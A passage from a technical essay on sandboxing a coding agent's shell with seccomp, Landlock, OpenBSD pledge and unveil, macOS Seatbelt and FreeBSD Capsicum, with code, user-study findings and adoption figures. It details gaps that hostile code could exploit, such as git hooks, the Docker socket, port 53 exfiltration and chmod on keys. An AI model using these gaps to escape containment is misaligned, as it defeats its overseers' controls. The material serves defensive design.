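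A trace can also miss calls that the program needs. P5 pasted strace's output into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version allowed every call by default, which P5 noticed and corrected. The next version broke after a few rounds, when the program tried to rename its log. The log hadn't grown large enough for that during the trace, so the trace didn't include the call. P5 found the missing call after a hint from the researchers, and took longer than anyone else who finished. P1 and P5 also left out `exit_group`, which the watchdog needs when it stops with an error, because they had looked only at its normal operation. P7's filter once killed the program over a call that the kernel uses internally to resume an interrupted sleep, and P7 couldn't reproduce the failure.

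The C library may use different system calls for the same function on different machines. For portability, P3 searched the kernel's source for these variants and added 298 lines of code, while P1 added 19. P4 copied a filter in raw BPF from earlier work and spent the session trying to understand it.

Only P2 restricted system call arguments. P2's filter allowed only short writes to standard output and the two log files, and only ordinary internet sockets. Some of the others left arguments unrestricted because they considered the calls harmless, and some because they didn't want to revise the filter whenever the program changed. P3 pointed out that a rule about address families would break if the server moved to IPv6.

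None of the developers restructured the watchdog to open its files and connections before the filter took effect, which would have made a stricter filter possible. P2 didn't want to modify an entire program just to use seccomp properly. Without that change, even the nine calls P1 allowed include opening and renaming files. Since the filter can't read paths, a hijacked watchdog could overwrite or rename any file its user has permission to change.

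Alhindi and Hallett call their sample tiny and don't claim that the results generalise. Recruitment took several months, even though participants were paid about $250 for a 90-minute session. The developers worked under observation on a program they hadn't written, and they might have found some of their mistakes with more time. Still, they had relevant experience and were given a very easy program. Most thought developers have to learn a great deal before using seccomp, and several wanted a simpler layer on top, with permissions for broad activities such as file access. P2 wanted automation, and researchers have built tools that derive filters from a program's code.

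### A filter for an agent's shell

The watchdog's developers could at least read all of its code, but an agent's shell may start any program on the machine, including one the agent hasn't written yet. The shell's filter must allow the call that starts a program and the memory and file calls that programs make while loading. A shell needs many of the permissions that made P5's and P7's filters too broad.

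Tracing the agent for a week and allowing every system call it made wouldn't help much. The list of allowed calls would approach the full set that compilers, test runners and package managers make, and it would still lack any new call that a later tool needs. Today's models are far better at writing filters than the ChatGPT that P5 used, and one that read the watchdog's source could have spotted the renaming. But when an agent has a shell, the code that the filter must cover may not exist yet when someone writes the filter.

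A more realistic filter for an agent blocks a few operations that ordinary development rarely requires, such as mounting file systems, loading code into the kernel or controlling other processes through the debugging interface. Wang and Zheng use seccomp roughly this way. Sandlock enforces fixed rules about files and ports with another kernel mechanism, and uses the filter to refuse dangerous calls which that mechanism doesn't cover and to send selected calls to the supervisor. Python, make, Node and pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories.

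Blocking internet sockets is also practical for tasks that need no network. It is harder when a task installs packages, because `npm install` needs the network, the tests that follow often don't, and both may run in the same shell. Sandlock lets the harness detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access from then on. Hostile code can rename a program or write its own version of it, so Wang and Zheng use the program's name only to decide when to tighten the rules, and rely on the rules themselves to contain the code.

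## Rules about files and network access: Landlock, pledge, unveil and Seatbelt

A syscall filter can't distinguish a project file from a private key, because it receives only a pointer to the path. Other kernel mechanisms have rules that refer to directories, network ports or named groups of operations. Sandlock uses one of them, Landlock, to enforce its fixed rules about files and ports. Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13. OpenBSD, a Unix-like system known for prioritizing security, has pledge and unveil, and macOS has a mechanism usually called Seatbelt.

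### Making one project writable with Landlock

Landlock lets an ordinary process restrict itself and its future child processes without administrator rights. Its goal, according to the kernel documentation (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*), is to restrict "ambient rights", another name for ambient authority. The process still runs as the user and must pass the ordinary permission checks, but the Landlock rules must also allow each access they cover.

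A harness could use this code, shown without error handling, to start a shell that can change files in only one project:

```c
__u64 writing =
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE  | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_REG    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_DIR |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_DIR |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER;

/* 1. Create a ruleset that denies these rights by default */
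struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = { .handled_access_fs = writing };
int ruleset = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

/* 2. Grant them in the project directory and below */
struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
    .allowed_access = writing,
    .parent_fd = open("/home/ana/project", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};
landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0);

/* 3. Restrict this process, then turn it into the shell */
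prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(ruleset, 0);
execl("/bin/bash", "bash", NULL);
```

The first step lists the rights that the ruleset "handles". Landlock denies a handled right everywhere unless a rule grants it, and leaves almost all other rights unchanged. The list omits reading, so the shell can still read whatever the user can. The second step opens the project directory to get a descriptor for it, then adds a rule that grants the listed rights on everything beneath it. In the third step, the process gives up the ability to gain privileges through programs such as sudo, as it would before installing a seccomp filter, and applies the ruleset to itself, which it can't undo.

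When pytest writes its cache inside the project, the kernel finds the file, looks for rules on the directories above it and allows the write. A script that tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc` gets "permission denied", whether it uses `echo`, Python or a compiled program. A symbolic link from the project to `.bashrc` doesn't get around this, because the kernel checks the file the link leads to. A second thread can't get around it by changing the path text after the check either, because the kernel has already found the file. To be usable, this sandbox would also need to allow writes to a temporary directory and to `/dev/null`, where shell scripts discard output.

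To protect private keys, the harness would add the reading rights to the handled list and grant them only where programs need them. Landlock rules can only grant access, and a rule for a directory covers everything beneath it, so the harness can't grant read access to everything and then exclude `~/.ssh`. It has to list the system directories, the project and any language tools in the user's home directory. Git hooks inside the project raise the same problem. Git runs scripts from `.git/hooks` when the user commits, so an agent that can write there can plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. To keep that directory read-only, the harness has to grant write access separately to everything else in the project.

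### Layers and later versions

A restricted process can apply further rulesets, and as with seccomp filters, an access succeeds only if every layer allows it. For example, a harness could let the shell write to the whole project but let a package's install script write only to the dependency directory. Landlock allows at most 16 layers, so a long chain of tools that each add one could reach the limit.

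An agent's rights to a file depend on the file's location, so it might try to gain access by changing the location. It could create a hard link (a second name for the same file) to `~/.bashrc` inside the project and edit the file through that link. Landlock refuses any link or move that would give the agent more rights to a file than it had before. The first version refused all moves between directories.

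Landlock numbers the versions of its interface. Salaün's documentation of October 2026 describes version 12, while Salaün's June edition stopped at version 10.

| Version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reading, writing, running, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Controlled moves and links between directories |
| 3 | Truncation, which means cutting a file short or emptying it |
| 4 | TCP ports |
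| 5 | Control commands sent to devices |
| 6 | Signals, and local sockets without a file path, that lead outside the sandbox |
| 7 | Choices about which refusals the kernel logs |
| 8 | Applying a ruleset to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | Local sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | UDP ports |
| 11 | Giving up new privileges in the same call that applies the ruleset |
| 12 | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

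Several of these versions closed serious gaps. Before version 3, Landlock could deny a program write access to a file but couldn't stop it from emptying the file. Before version 9, file rules didn't cover connections to local sockets, such as the one that controls Docker. A program with access to that socket can ask Docker, which usually runs as root, to start a container with the host's whole disk attached. Version 12 covers namespaces, which give a process its own view of resources such as the network. An ordinary process can often create a "user namespace" and receive every Linux capability inside it, which exposes more kernel code to attack.

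Landlock can't yet restrict `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, or `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates. An agent in the sandbox above could therefore change the permissions on the user's private key even though it can't change the key itself. A seccomp filter can block `chmod`, but it would do so for every file, including a script that the agent has just written and needs to make executable.

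Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach to older kernels, in which a program checks the Landlock version and drops any rights the kernel doesn't support. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the sample code prints a message and continues without it. This makes sense for a document viewer, which would otherwise stop working on many machines. It is less suitable for an agent, because a user who turned off approval prompts because of the sandbox may not notice that the sandbox is missing. A harness would do better to refuse to start or to turn the prompts back on.

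### Promises and visible paths in OpenBSD

OpenBSD splits file access and other operations between two system calls. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* describes about three dozen named groups of operations, called promises. A program lists the promises it will need from then on, and the kernel takes away the rest. The other call, unveil, makes chosen paths visible and hides everything else. A program that only edits files in one project could start with these two lines:

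```c
unveil("/home/ana/project", "rwc");
pledge("stdio rpath wpath cpath", NULL);
```

The letters in the first line allow reading, writing, and creating or deleting. In the second line, `stdio` covers basic operations such as managing memory and using files that are already open, and the other three promises cover reading, writing and creating files by path. The second line omits `inet`, so the program can't open internet connections. It also omits `proc` and `exec`, so the program can't start other programs, and `unveil`, so it can't make more paths visible.

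In pledge, the single word `stdio` permits about 70 system calls. The developers who sandboxed a small watchdog with seccomp had to find and list such calls themselves, and some missed one. With pledge, they could have written a few words instead, without having to know which variant of a call the C library uses on a given machine.

Pledge sets looser limits than seccomp. Kees Cook, in *evolution of seccomp* (2015), described it as the same idea "with less granularity". *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) compares programs that use both. The seccomp filter for arping, a network tool, allows nine system calls and restricts some of their arguments. The OpenBSD version can use every call in the `stdio` promise and those in a second promise for the terminal, and it can see the entire file system. But developers don't always use seccomp's extra precision.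 The filter for the desktop background program xwallpaper copies the list of calls that `stdio` allows. In gmid, a small server, the seccomp code is also longer, at 549 lines compared with 96 for pledge and unveil.

Pledge alone doesn't protect particular files. Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* uses the Chrome browser to explain why unveil was needed. OpenBSD's developers had pledged each of Chrome's processes, but a process allowed to read files "could still go after my ssh keys".

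Unlike Landlock, unveil allows exceptions within a directory. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the most specific path determines the permissions, so adding `unveil("/home/ana/project/.git/hooks", "r")` before the pledge call would keep the hooks read-only in an otherwise writable project.

The kernel normally kills a program that breaks its pledge promises, but if those promises include `error`, it returns an error in most cases instead. When a program tries to open a path hidden by unveil, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. This could mislead an agent into trying to create a configuration file that already exists.

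### When a restricted program starts another

A Landlock ruleset stays in force when a process starts another program, but under OpenBSD the new program "starts running without any unveils", according to the manual. It also starts without a pledge unless the parent has passed a second list of promises, the argument left as `NULL` in the example. If the parent has passed that list, the new program starts with those promises, and the kernel refuses to start programs like sudo that would change the user's identity.

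If a harness called unveil and then started bash, bash would see the whole file system again. Pledge's second list could keep bash off the network, but it couldn't confine bash to a project. In slides from before unveil's first release, Beck writes that promises for child programs are "not easy to use" and need to be combined with unveil. The slides also list a long-term goal close to what a coding agent needs, a command that would put any program under a pledge, with `make build` as a possible use.

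OpenBSD's developers had reasons for this design. The manual says unveil protects a program whose own developer has applied it carefully, and calls hiding parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept", because programs misbehave when their files disappear. The design can also make a sandbox tighter. The gmid server, for example, starts scripts that may need more access than the server does. Because those scripts would have inherited a seccomp filter, gmid's developer had to split the server into two processes and could restrict only one of them with seccomp. The developer could restrict both with pledge and unveil.

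In their slides, OpenBSD's developers describe a pledge as a "2nd specification" of the program, which the programmer writes into it. For an agent's shell, someone outside the program has to write the specification, and the limits have to carry over to programs that weren't written to use them. Landlock can meet both requirements. *Island* (Salaün, 2026) is a tool that applies Landlock to ordinary shell commands. According to Salaün's announcement, it chooses a profile by the working directory, so commands run in different projects can get different rules.

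### What OpenBSD's adoption figures show

All these mechanisms are optional, and developers on most systems have largely ignored them. OpenBSD is an exception. *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) tracked the use of pledge and unveil over 19 OpenBSD releases. Adoption grew roughly linearly, and developers had changed many programs to use the calls before either one appeared in an official release. Larger programs didn't consistently contain more of these calls than smaller ones. Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is "not necessarily as troublesome" as the literature often suggests.

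That conclusion is fair for OpenBSD, but its developers control much more than most people who write sandbox rules. They maintain the kernel, the C library and the standard programs as one system, so they can change any of these to suit the others. According to an earlier edition of OpenBSD's *pledge* manual, they chose the promises by studying what many programs do. They split the program that sets the clock into three processes, only one of which can set the time. They also made the library code that looks up internet names open a special type of socket, so the kernel can let a program look up names without giving it any other network access. They removed a promise for temporary files when it no longer seemed worthwhile.

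The same developers have had less success with software from outside the project, which is mostly what an agent's shell runs. Alhindi and Hallett found that 33 of the 36 processes running after OpenBSD starts use pledge or unveil, compared with 5 of 120 that use seccomp on Debian Linux. Only 1.48% of the 7,700 OpenBSD add-on packages they examined used pledge or unveil directly. *Pledge*, an independent assessment by isopenbsdsecu.re, praises the mechanism but says that large external programs are hard to split up and that the rules for Firefox allow "pretty much everything".

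Adoption figures also don't measure how strict the rules are. The same assessment lists about thirty places in the 2019 source code where programs with network access could also write or create files, with no unveil on the same line. But programs were still adopting unveil at the time. Before unveil's release, Beck had counted about 40 programs in the base system that used it, and isopenbsdsecu.re's *Unveil* gives 77 by October 2019.

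Developers have adopted Landlock more slowly. In 2023, Alhindi and Hallett found no package in Debian or Fedora that actually used it for sandboxing. The project's *Integrations* page now lists a range of programs, including Codex CLI, although *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex now keeps Landlock only as a fallback. Sakkinen (2026) still described Landlock as little used by applications when he announced an experimental Landlock sandbox for agents in *Landstrip*.

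### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

On macOS, a user can restrict a program from outside with a text file. The rules of this file, called a profile, can cover file paths, network access and which programs may run. reverse.put.as' *Apple Sandbox Guide v1.0* (2011) describes the profile language as a dialect of Scheme, an old programming language with many parentheses. This profile, which extends an example from technoclub's *sandbox-exec*, makes one project writable, hides the user's SSH keys and blocks the network:

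```scheme
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
(deny file-read-data (subpath "/Users/ana/.ssh"))
```

Later rules override earlier ones, so the fifth line makes an exception to the fourth, which Landlock doesn't allow. The command `sandbox-exec -f agent.sb zsh` starts a shell under the profile. Unlike unveil's restrictions, the profile also applies to every program the shell starts. As with the Landlock example, the profile would need a few more writable paths for everyday work.

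The profile allows any operation it has no rule for. Trail of Bits, a security company, recommends starting with `(deny default)` instead and adding permissions until the program works. It also advises writing a separate profile for each of a tool's subcommands when the subcommands do very different things. A tool for JavaScript projects might need to write files when it builds a site and to accept connections when it serves one. A small script then picks the profile that matches the subcommand. This comes closer to limiting each task separately, but someone has to study each subcommand beforehand.

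Apple's manual page, *sandbox-exec(1)*, marks the command as deprecated and directs developers to App Sandbox, a feature for packaged applications. jmmv.dev (2019) reported that this warning had already been there for at least two major versions of macOS. The command still worked without problems on macOS 15 in March 2026, according to gastown.dev's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026), which lists Claude Code, Codex and Chromium among the command's users. The report predicts that the command will survive because Apple's own services depend on the kernel mechanism, for which macOS includes more than 100 profiles. That is a good reason to expect the kernel mechanism to stay, but Apple could still remove the command or change the profile language.

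### What paths and ports leave out

All of these rules depend on where a file is or what kind of operation a program requests, so they can't take purpose into account. As with the API key meant for a single upload, a rule can let the tests read a file of passwords but can't restrict the passwords to testing.

Network rules are coarser than file rules. When an agent installs a package from `registry.npmjs.org`, the installer looks up the domain's numeric address, then requests a connection to that address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The connection request to the kernel doesn't include the domain name. Many sites can share one address, and a site's address can change, so even a rule about addresses would be a poor substitute for a rule about domains.

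Landlock's network rules specify ports but not addresses, so permission to connect to port 443 covers both the package registry and an attacker's web server. Salaün's example allows port 53 so that programs can look up domain names, but a hostile program could also send stolen data to any server that listens on that port.

A common answer is an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all of the sandbox's network traffic and can refuse destinations by name. Landlock alone can't enforce this, because a rule that allows only the proxy's port also allows connections to the same port on any other machine. The harness needs another mechanism to block the other routes, such as a separate network namespace or a supervisor like Sandlock's that checks addresses.

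A process can also keep using files it opened before it was restricted, as it can with open sockets under seccomp. Landlock doesn't apply its file rules to those files, and pledge lets a program with only `stdio` use whatever it already has open. A harness has to close these files as well as the sockets before it starts a shell.

OpenBSD's developers use this behaviour on purpose. Their clock program loads the certificates for its encrypted connections into memory, then gives up access to the file system. Similarly, if an agent needs one file from outside the project, a harness could open that file for reading and start the shell with the descriptor, without making the file's directory readable.

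## Capability mode in Capsicum

When a harness opens a file and hands the shell its descriptor, the descriptor works as a capability. Capsicum, part of the Unix-like system FreeBSD, builds a whole sandbox from such capabilities. Watson, Anderson and colleagues designed it to add capabilities to ordinary Unix while keeping the system calls that existing programs use (*Capsicum*, 2010). It was an optional experimental feature in FreeBSD 9.0 and has been on by default since 10.0, according to the University of Cambridge's *Capsicum* page.

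### Giving up global names

A process enters capability mode, Capsicum's sandbox, by calling `cap_enter`, which takes no arguments. The call sets a process flag that nothing can clear and every child process inherits. In this mode, the process can act only through the capabilities it holds and can't look up objects by global names.

Global names include file paths, process IDs, internet addresses and the names of shared memory areas. A process in capability mode can't open `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, connect to a server by its address or stop another process by its ID. The kernel also blocks management operations such as rebooting the machine.

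Some system calls have both harmless and sensitive uses. `sysctl`, for example, can report a process's own memory layout, but it can also list the whole machine's network connections. Watson and colleagues allowed about 30 of its 3,000 parameters and blocked the rest. FreeBSD's current *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page puts the number at about 60 of more than 15,000.

With seccomp, developers have to make such choices for each program, and the seven developers who sandboxed the same small watchdog made different ones. With Capsicum, the kernel's developers make these choices once for all programs, and a program's developer decides only which descriptors the program keeps.

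### What a descriptor permits

Ordinary Unix descriptors are too permissive for this purpose. *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum* (Anderson, Godfrey and Watson, 2017) gives the example of a program that opens a file read-only and then uses the same descriptor to change the file's permissions. Most Unix systems allow this if the user owns the file.

Capsicum attaches a set of rights to each file descriptor. The 2010 version had about 60 rights, including separate ones to read a file, write to it and change its permissions. A process can remove rights from a descriptor but can never add any, so a hostile program that is given a descriptor with only the right to read can do nothing else with it.

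A descriptor for a directory gives access to everything beneath it. This code, shown without error handling, prepares a process that may use one project and write to one results file:

```c
int project = open("/home/ana/project", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int results = open("/home/ana/results.txt", O_WRONLY);

cap_rights_t r;
cap_rights_limit(results, cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_WRITE));
cap_enter();

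openat(project, "tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY);         /* works */
openat(project, "../.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY);          /* refused */
open("/home/ana/project/tests/test_login.py", O_RDONLY);  /* refused */
```

`openat` looks up a path starting from a directory descriptor. The last line fails because it starts from the global root directory, even though it refers to the same file as the first `openat` call. Files opened through `project` inherit its rights, so removing its right to write would make the whole tree read-only for this process.

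The 2010 version of Capsicum refused every path containing `..`, even if the path never left the directory. Watson and colleagues had considered refusing `..` only when it would lead above the top directory, but two cooperating sandboxes could escape undetected by moving directories during a lookup. They chose the simpler rule and accepted that it would block some legitimate paths.

A process can also send a descriptor to another running process through a local socket. This lets a program outside the sandbox give a sandboxed process access to one more object without loosening any rule. Anderson and colleagues describe how applications from Apple's Mac App Store open files through a "powerbox", a trusted file dialogue that runs outside the application's sandbox. When the user picks a file in the dialogue, the application gets access to it without a separate permission prompt. A harness could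 do something similar when an agent needs a file from outside the project.

### Checks inside the kernel

A seccomp filter runs when a system call enters the kernel, before the kernel has found the file or socket that the call refers to. Capsicum's main checks come later, in two kernel functions. It blocks global paths in `namei`, which handles all path lookups. In `fget`, which finds the object behind a descriptor number, it compares the descriptor's rights with those the operation requires.

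`fexecve` shows why the location of the check matters. It starts a program from a descriptor instead of a path, so nothing in the call would indicate to a filter at the entrance that it uses global names. But most program files contain the path of a run-time linker, the program that loads shared libraries, and the kernel opens that path itself. The check in `namei` catches this. Watson and colleagues also added a required argument to `fget` for the rights the caller needs. Any kernel code that still used the old form failed to compile, which helped them find places they had missed.

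Anderson's *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* (2017) argues that filters make inconsistent policies easy to write. In one example, a filter blocks unrestricted use of `open` but allows `openat`, which can open the same files. Anderson also points out that the meaning of a path can change even if its text doesn't: "A path is a list of instructions, not a name." If someone replaces a directory with a symbolic link after a supervisor has approved a path, the kernel may open a different file. Capsicum avoids this race because it does the check during the lookup.

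Anderson helped design Capsicum, and the comparison doesn't cover Landlock, which also checks access inside the kernel. Capsicum still has the advantage that it covered more kinds of names from the start, whereas Landlock's developers added them version by version.

One drawback is that a program's policy is part of its code, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge leaves no separate specification to analyse. To find out what an agent may do, a team can read a Seatbelt profile or a list of command rules, but with Capsicum it would have to read the code that starts the sandbox or inspect the descriptors of a running process.

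### Converting tcpdump

tcpdump captures network packets and prints them in readable form. Its parsing code handles untrusted data and has a long history of security holes. Because tcpdump opens its capture device early and then processes packets in a loop, Watson and colleagues could sandbox it by adding two lines just before the loop. The first calls `cap_enter`, and the second reports an error if the call fails.

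An attacker who takes over the parsing code can no longer open the user's files or connect to a server. But `cap_enter` doesn't close anything the process already has open. When Watson and colleagues listed tcpdump's remaining descriptors, they found one with full access to the user's terminal, which would let an attacker read keystrokes. They added six lines to limit the rights on the standard descriptors, so that tcpdump could write its output and error messages but couldn't read from the terminal.

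A trace of the running program revealed another problem. tcpdump can display host names instead of numeric addresses, which it looks up through the C library. The library doesn't read its configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, until the first lookup, and by then the process was in capability mode. The kernel blocked the library from opening the file and then from contacting a name server. Watson and colleagues note that large programs often postpone such setup until they need it, in code spread across many libraries. They fixed tcpdump by sending its lookups to a separate local program.

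FreeBSD now includes a general version of this fix, a library called libcasper. Before a program enters capability mode, it opens a channel to a helper process outside the sandbox, through which it can later request particular operations. *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* (Freeland, 2025) shows how to limit a network helper so that it will only look up `freebsd.org` on port 80. Without such limits, the sandboxed program can use everything the helper offers. Like a seccomp supervisor, the helper is part of the trusted computing base.

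Descriptors can also restrict network access more finely than port rules can. A harness could connect to one package registry and pass the connected socket to a process in capability mode. The process could then exchange data with that server but couldn't connect to another. But `npm` and similar tools are written to open their own connections, so someone would have to modify them or supply a helper.

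### Splitting gzip and Chromium

The compression program gzip needed more work. It can't open all its files and then enter capability mode, because a user can give it a long list of files, which it opens as it runs. Watson and colleagues split it into two processes. One keeps the user's authority and opens each pair of input and output files. The other runs in capability mode, receives the two descriptors and executes the compression code, where earlier security holes had been.

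The split added 409 lines, about 16% of gzip's source code, mostly to package requests and replies between the processes. It also introduced a bug that the compiler could not detect. The new code didn't pass the global variable for the compression level to the second process, so the sandboxed gzip used the wrong level and at first ran faster than the original. After the fix, the sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started, which is negligible for all but the smallest files.

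Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, was easier to convert because its developers had already split it up. Separate "renderer" processes handle web pages and ask the main process for anything they can't do themselves. Chromium's developers had sandboxed the renderers differently on each operating system, so Watson and colleagues could compare the amount of code each mechanism required:

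| Mechanism | Lines of code | Drawback they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | Renderers could still contact any server |
| seccomp on Linux | 11,301 | Renderers could still read any file |
| chroot on Linux | 605 | No network limits, and setup required root's power |
| Seatbelt on macOS | 560 | Broad rights, with rules separate from the code |
| SELinux on Linux | 200 | All renderers shared one broad set of rights |
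| Capsicum on FreeBSD | 100 | No separate policy to analyse |

The old Unix call chroot confines a process to one directory tree, and SELinux enforces an administrator's rules about labelled files and programs.

The seccomp figure predates filter programs. Chromium was using strict mode, so its developers had to write code that forwarded most system calls to a trusted thread. A modern filter would be much shorter. The Capsicum figure leaves out the work of splitting the browser into processes, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that 100 lines would not have been enough without that work. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that capability mode takes little code to add to a program whose parts already request resources from one another.

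The conversion may never have reached FreeBSD's users. In vermaden's forum thread *FreeBSD Capsicum vs. Linux Seccomp Process Sandboxing*, started in March 2026, a commenter wrote that the conversion was experimental and never became part of FreeBSD's official Chromium package.

### Few packages use any of these mechanisms

Between April and August 2023, Alhindi and Hallett searched the source code of packages on four operating systems for calls to seccomp, Landlock, Capsicum, pledge and unveil. Few packages used any of them directly:

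| System | Packages | Direct use | Depend on a package that uses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 24.71% |
| Debian Linux | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 16.97% |
| Fedora Linux | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 37.28% |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 45.18% |

These percentages are rough because the search covered mainly C and C++ code, while the totals include packages that contain only documentation. Debian's 406 packages include 97 versions of Firefox. The figures for indirect use are a weak measure of protection, because a package counts even if it uses a sandboxed program for one minor task.

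The amount of code Capsicum requires can't explain FreeBSD's low figure. The developer of the small server gmid needed only 28 lines for it, fewer than for seccomp or for pledge and unveil. The developer's post about the work, *gmid sandbox*, calls Capsicum "probably the easiest of the three to understand" but also the least flexible. A program has to stop using global names altogether, so its developer may have to reorganise it. The developers of lowdown, a text-formatting library, used pledge both before and after the program opens its files, but Capsicum only afterwards.

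The survey also left out the programs that come with FreeBSD, where Capsicum is more common. DevSecFlops' *source code sandboxing* (2025) reports "fairly good traction within FreeBSD", but it draws partly on Alhindi and Hallett's data and doesn't give a newer percentage. Even so, when Alhindi and Hallett started a fresh FreeBSD installation, only 3 of its 47 processes used Capsicum, a far smaller share than used pledge or unveil on OpenBSD.

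Most developers who run coding agents can't use Capsicum because it isn't part of standard Linux or macOS. *A Taste of Capsicum*, a shorter version of the 2010 paper, said a Linux port was under way. A commenter in the forum thread *Capsicum vs seccomp* now describes Google's port as an unmaintained fork.

### CloudABI and WebAssembly

Ed Schouten's CloudABI went further than Capsicum by removing global names from the programming interface. It offered roughly the standard Unix calls, except those that don't work with capabilities. A developer who ported tcpdump to such a system would have found the name lookup problem when the code failed to compile.

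CloudABI needed programs built specially for it, and few developers built them. Nuxi, the project behind CloudABI, says on its page that it "never got enough traction to be sustainable". In *devel/cloudabi: Sunset all ports*, Engberg (2024) proposed removing the CloudABI packages from FreeBSD because nobody had maintained them since 2020, and set them to expire at the end of November 2024.

Nuxi's page recommends the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), whose design CloudABI inspired. WebAssembly is a format for programs that run on a conceptual machine instead of a particular processor. It began in web browsers, where programs have no direct access to files, so developers who wanted to use it elsewhere needed a standard way to reach the operating system. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) announced an effort to create one.

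A WASI program starts with access only to files in "preopened" directories, which its launcher opens in advance. When the program opens a file by path, its C library finds the matching directory and looks up the rest of the path from there, so the developer can keep writing ordinary `open` calls. The WebAssembly runtime, an ordinary program, enforces the limits and is therefore part of the trusted computing base. An agent could run a formatter or a parser this way, but the compilers and test runners already on a developer's machine would first need WebAssembly versions.

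### Why ordinary tools fail in capability mode

Suppose a harness on FreeBSD opened a project directory, called `cap_enter` and somehow got an unmodified shell running. If the agent then asked the shell to run `cc main.c`, which compiles a C program, it would fail at almost every step:

1. The shell searches for `cc` in directories such as `/usr/bin`. These are global paths, so the kernel refuses.
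2. Even if the shell had a descriptor for the compiler's file, the kernel would need the path of the run-time linker to start it.
3. The linker would then look for the compiler's shared libraries by path.
4. The compiler would try to open `main.c`. A plain file name starts from the current directory, and capability mode refuses that too unless the program passes a directory descriptor.
5. The compiler would also need standard header files, a temporary directory and other programs that it starts itself.

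A package manager has all these problems and must also look up a server, connect to it and run install scripts that start more programs. Even managing child processes is difficult, because Unix programs refer to them by process ID. In an experiment described on the PostgreSQL wiki's *Capsicum* page, PostgreSQL running in capability mode got stuck when its main process tried to collect a child's exit status. Capsicum offers process descriptors to replace process IDs, but a program has to be written to use them.

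Anderson and colleagues tried to solve these problems without changing the programs. They modified FreeBSD's run-time linker so that a process could start it directly and pass it descriptors for the program and the library directories. A library called libpreopen replaces the C library's `open` with a version that turns a path into a lookup from a directory descriptor, much as a WASI program does. If a program bypasses this replacement, its request fails, because the kernel still enforces capability mode. A mistake in the translation can therefore break a program, but it can't give the program more access than its descriptors allow.

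A small launcher called capsh combined these parts and ran simple, unmodified programs in capability mode. It could start only one program at a time and had no interactive mode. The abstract of a related talk, *Towards Oblivious Sandboxing*, suggests that the approach could suit compilers but might never work for web browsers. In *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum* (2018), Gupta set out to extend the approach to the Clang compiler, noting that only simple applications worked at the time.

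### A shell that hands out descriptors

An ordinary shell passes a capability when it redirects a program's input from a file. When a user types `sort < names.txt`, the shell opens the file and starts `sort` with the descriptor, so `sort` doesn't need permission to open its input file. With `sort names.txt`, the shell passes only the name, and `sort` uses the user's authority to open the file.

A least-authority shell would treat both commands the first way. It would keep the user's authority, open the files named in a command and start the command in a sandbox with only the descriptors for those files. Watson and colleagues discuss an earlier shell of this kind, Mark Seaborn's Plash, as an alternative to rewriting programs like gzip one at a time. They expect this approach to work well for programs that only read input and write output. The approach is harder to apply to gzip's usual mode,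 which involves other operations on the user's files, because the shell would need information about how gzip works.

*SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a scripting language built on the same principle. A SHILL script can use only the files and directories that its caller passes to it, and each function has a "contract" stating which rights it needs. The main example is a script that compiles and tests students' homework. Its contract lets the script read a student's submission and the tests, create working directories and write to a grade log, but not use the network. A student's program therefore can't leak the tests, even though the script runs it.

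Moore and colleagues found that ordinary programs need far more files than users expect. Even `cat`, which prints a file, needed eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, in addition to those for its program file, input and output. The homework script failed at first because the OCaml compiler couldn't read its library directory, and then because a related tool couldn't write to `/tmp`. To spare users from working out each capability themselves, SHILL has "wallets", collections of capabilities that library functions assemble for a given program.

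SHILL runs on FreeBSD but doesn't use capability mode. A kernel module attaches the permitted rights to files and other objects, so unmodified programs can still open files by path. This makes SHILL much more practical than capability mode for existing tools. Most of the tasks that Moore and colleagues measured took at most 21% longer under SHILL, although a few very short or repetitive ones took up to six or seven times as long.

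Their installer for the text editor Emacs does the kind of work that coding agents often do. It has separate functions to download, compile, install and uninstall the program. Only the download function can use the network, and only the install function can write to the installation directory, though it can't change existing files there. An agent's harness could divide a package installation the same way, so that code from the package never runs with network access.

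A least-authority shell would also have stopped the malicious Rust dependency that Zhong and colleagues describe. The command `cargo build` doesn't include the path to the user's SSH key, so the shell wouldn't pass the key on, and the dependency's build script couldn't read it. But the command also leaves out the compiler's libraries and the project's source files, which the build needs. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a software package could list the directories it needs, and the shell would open them automatically.

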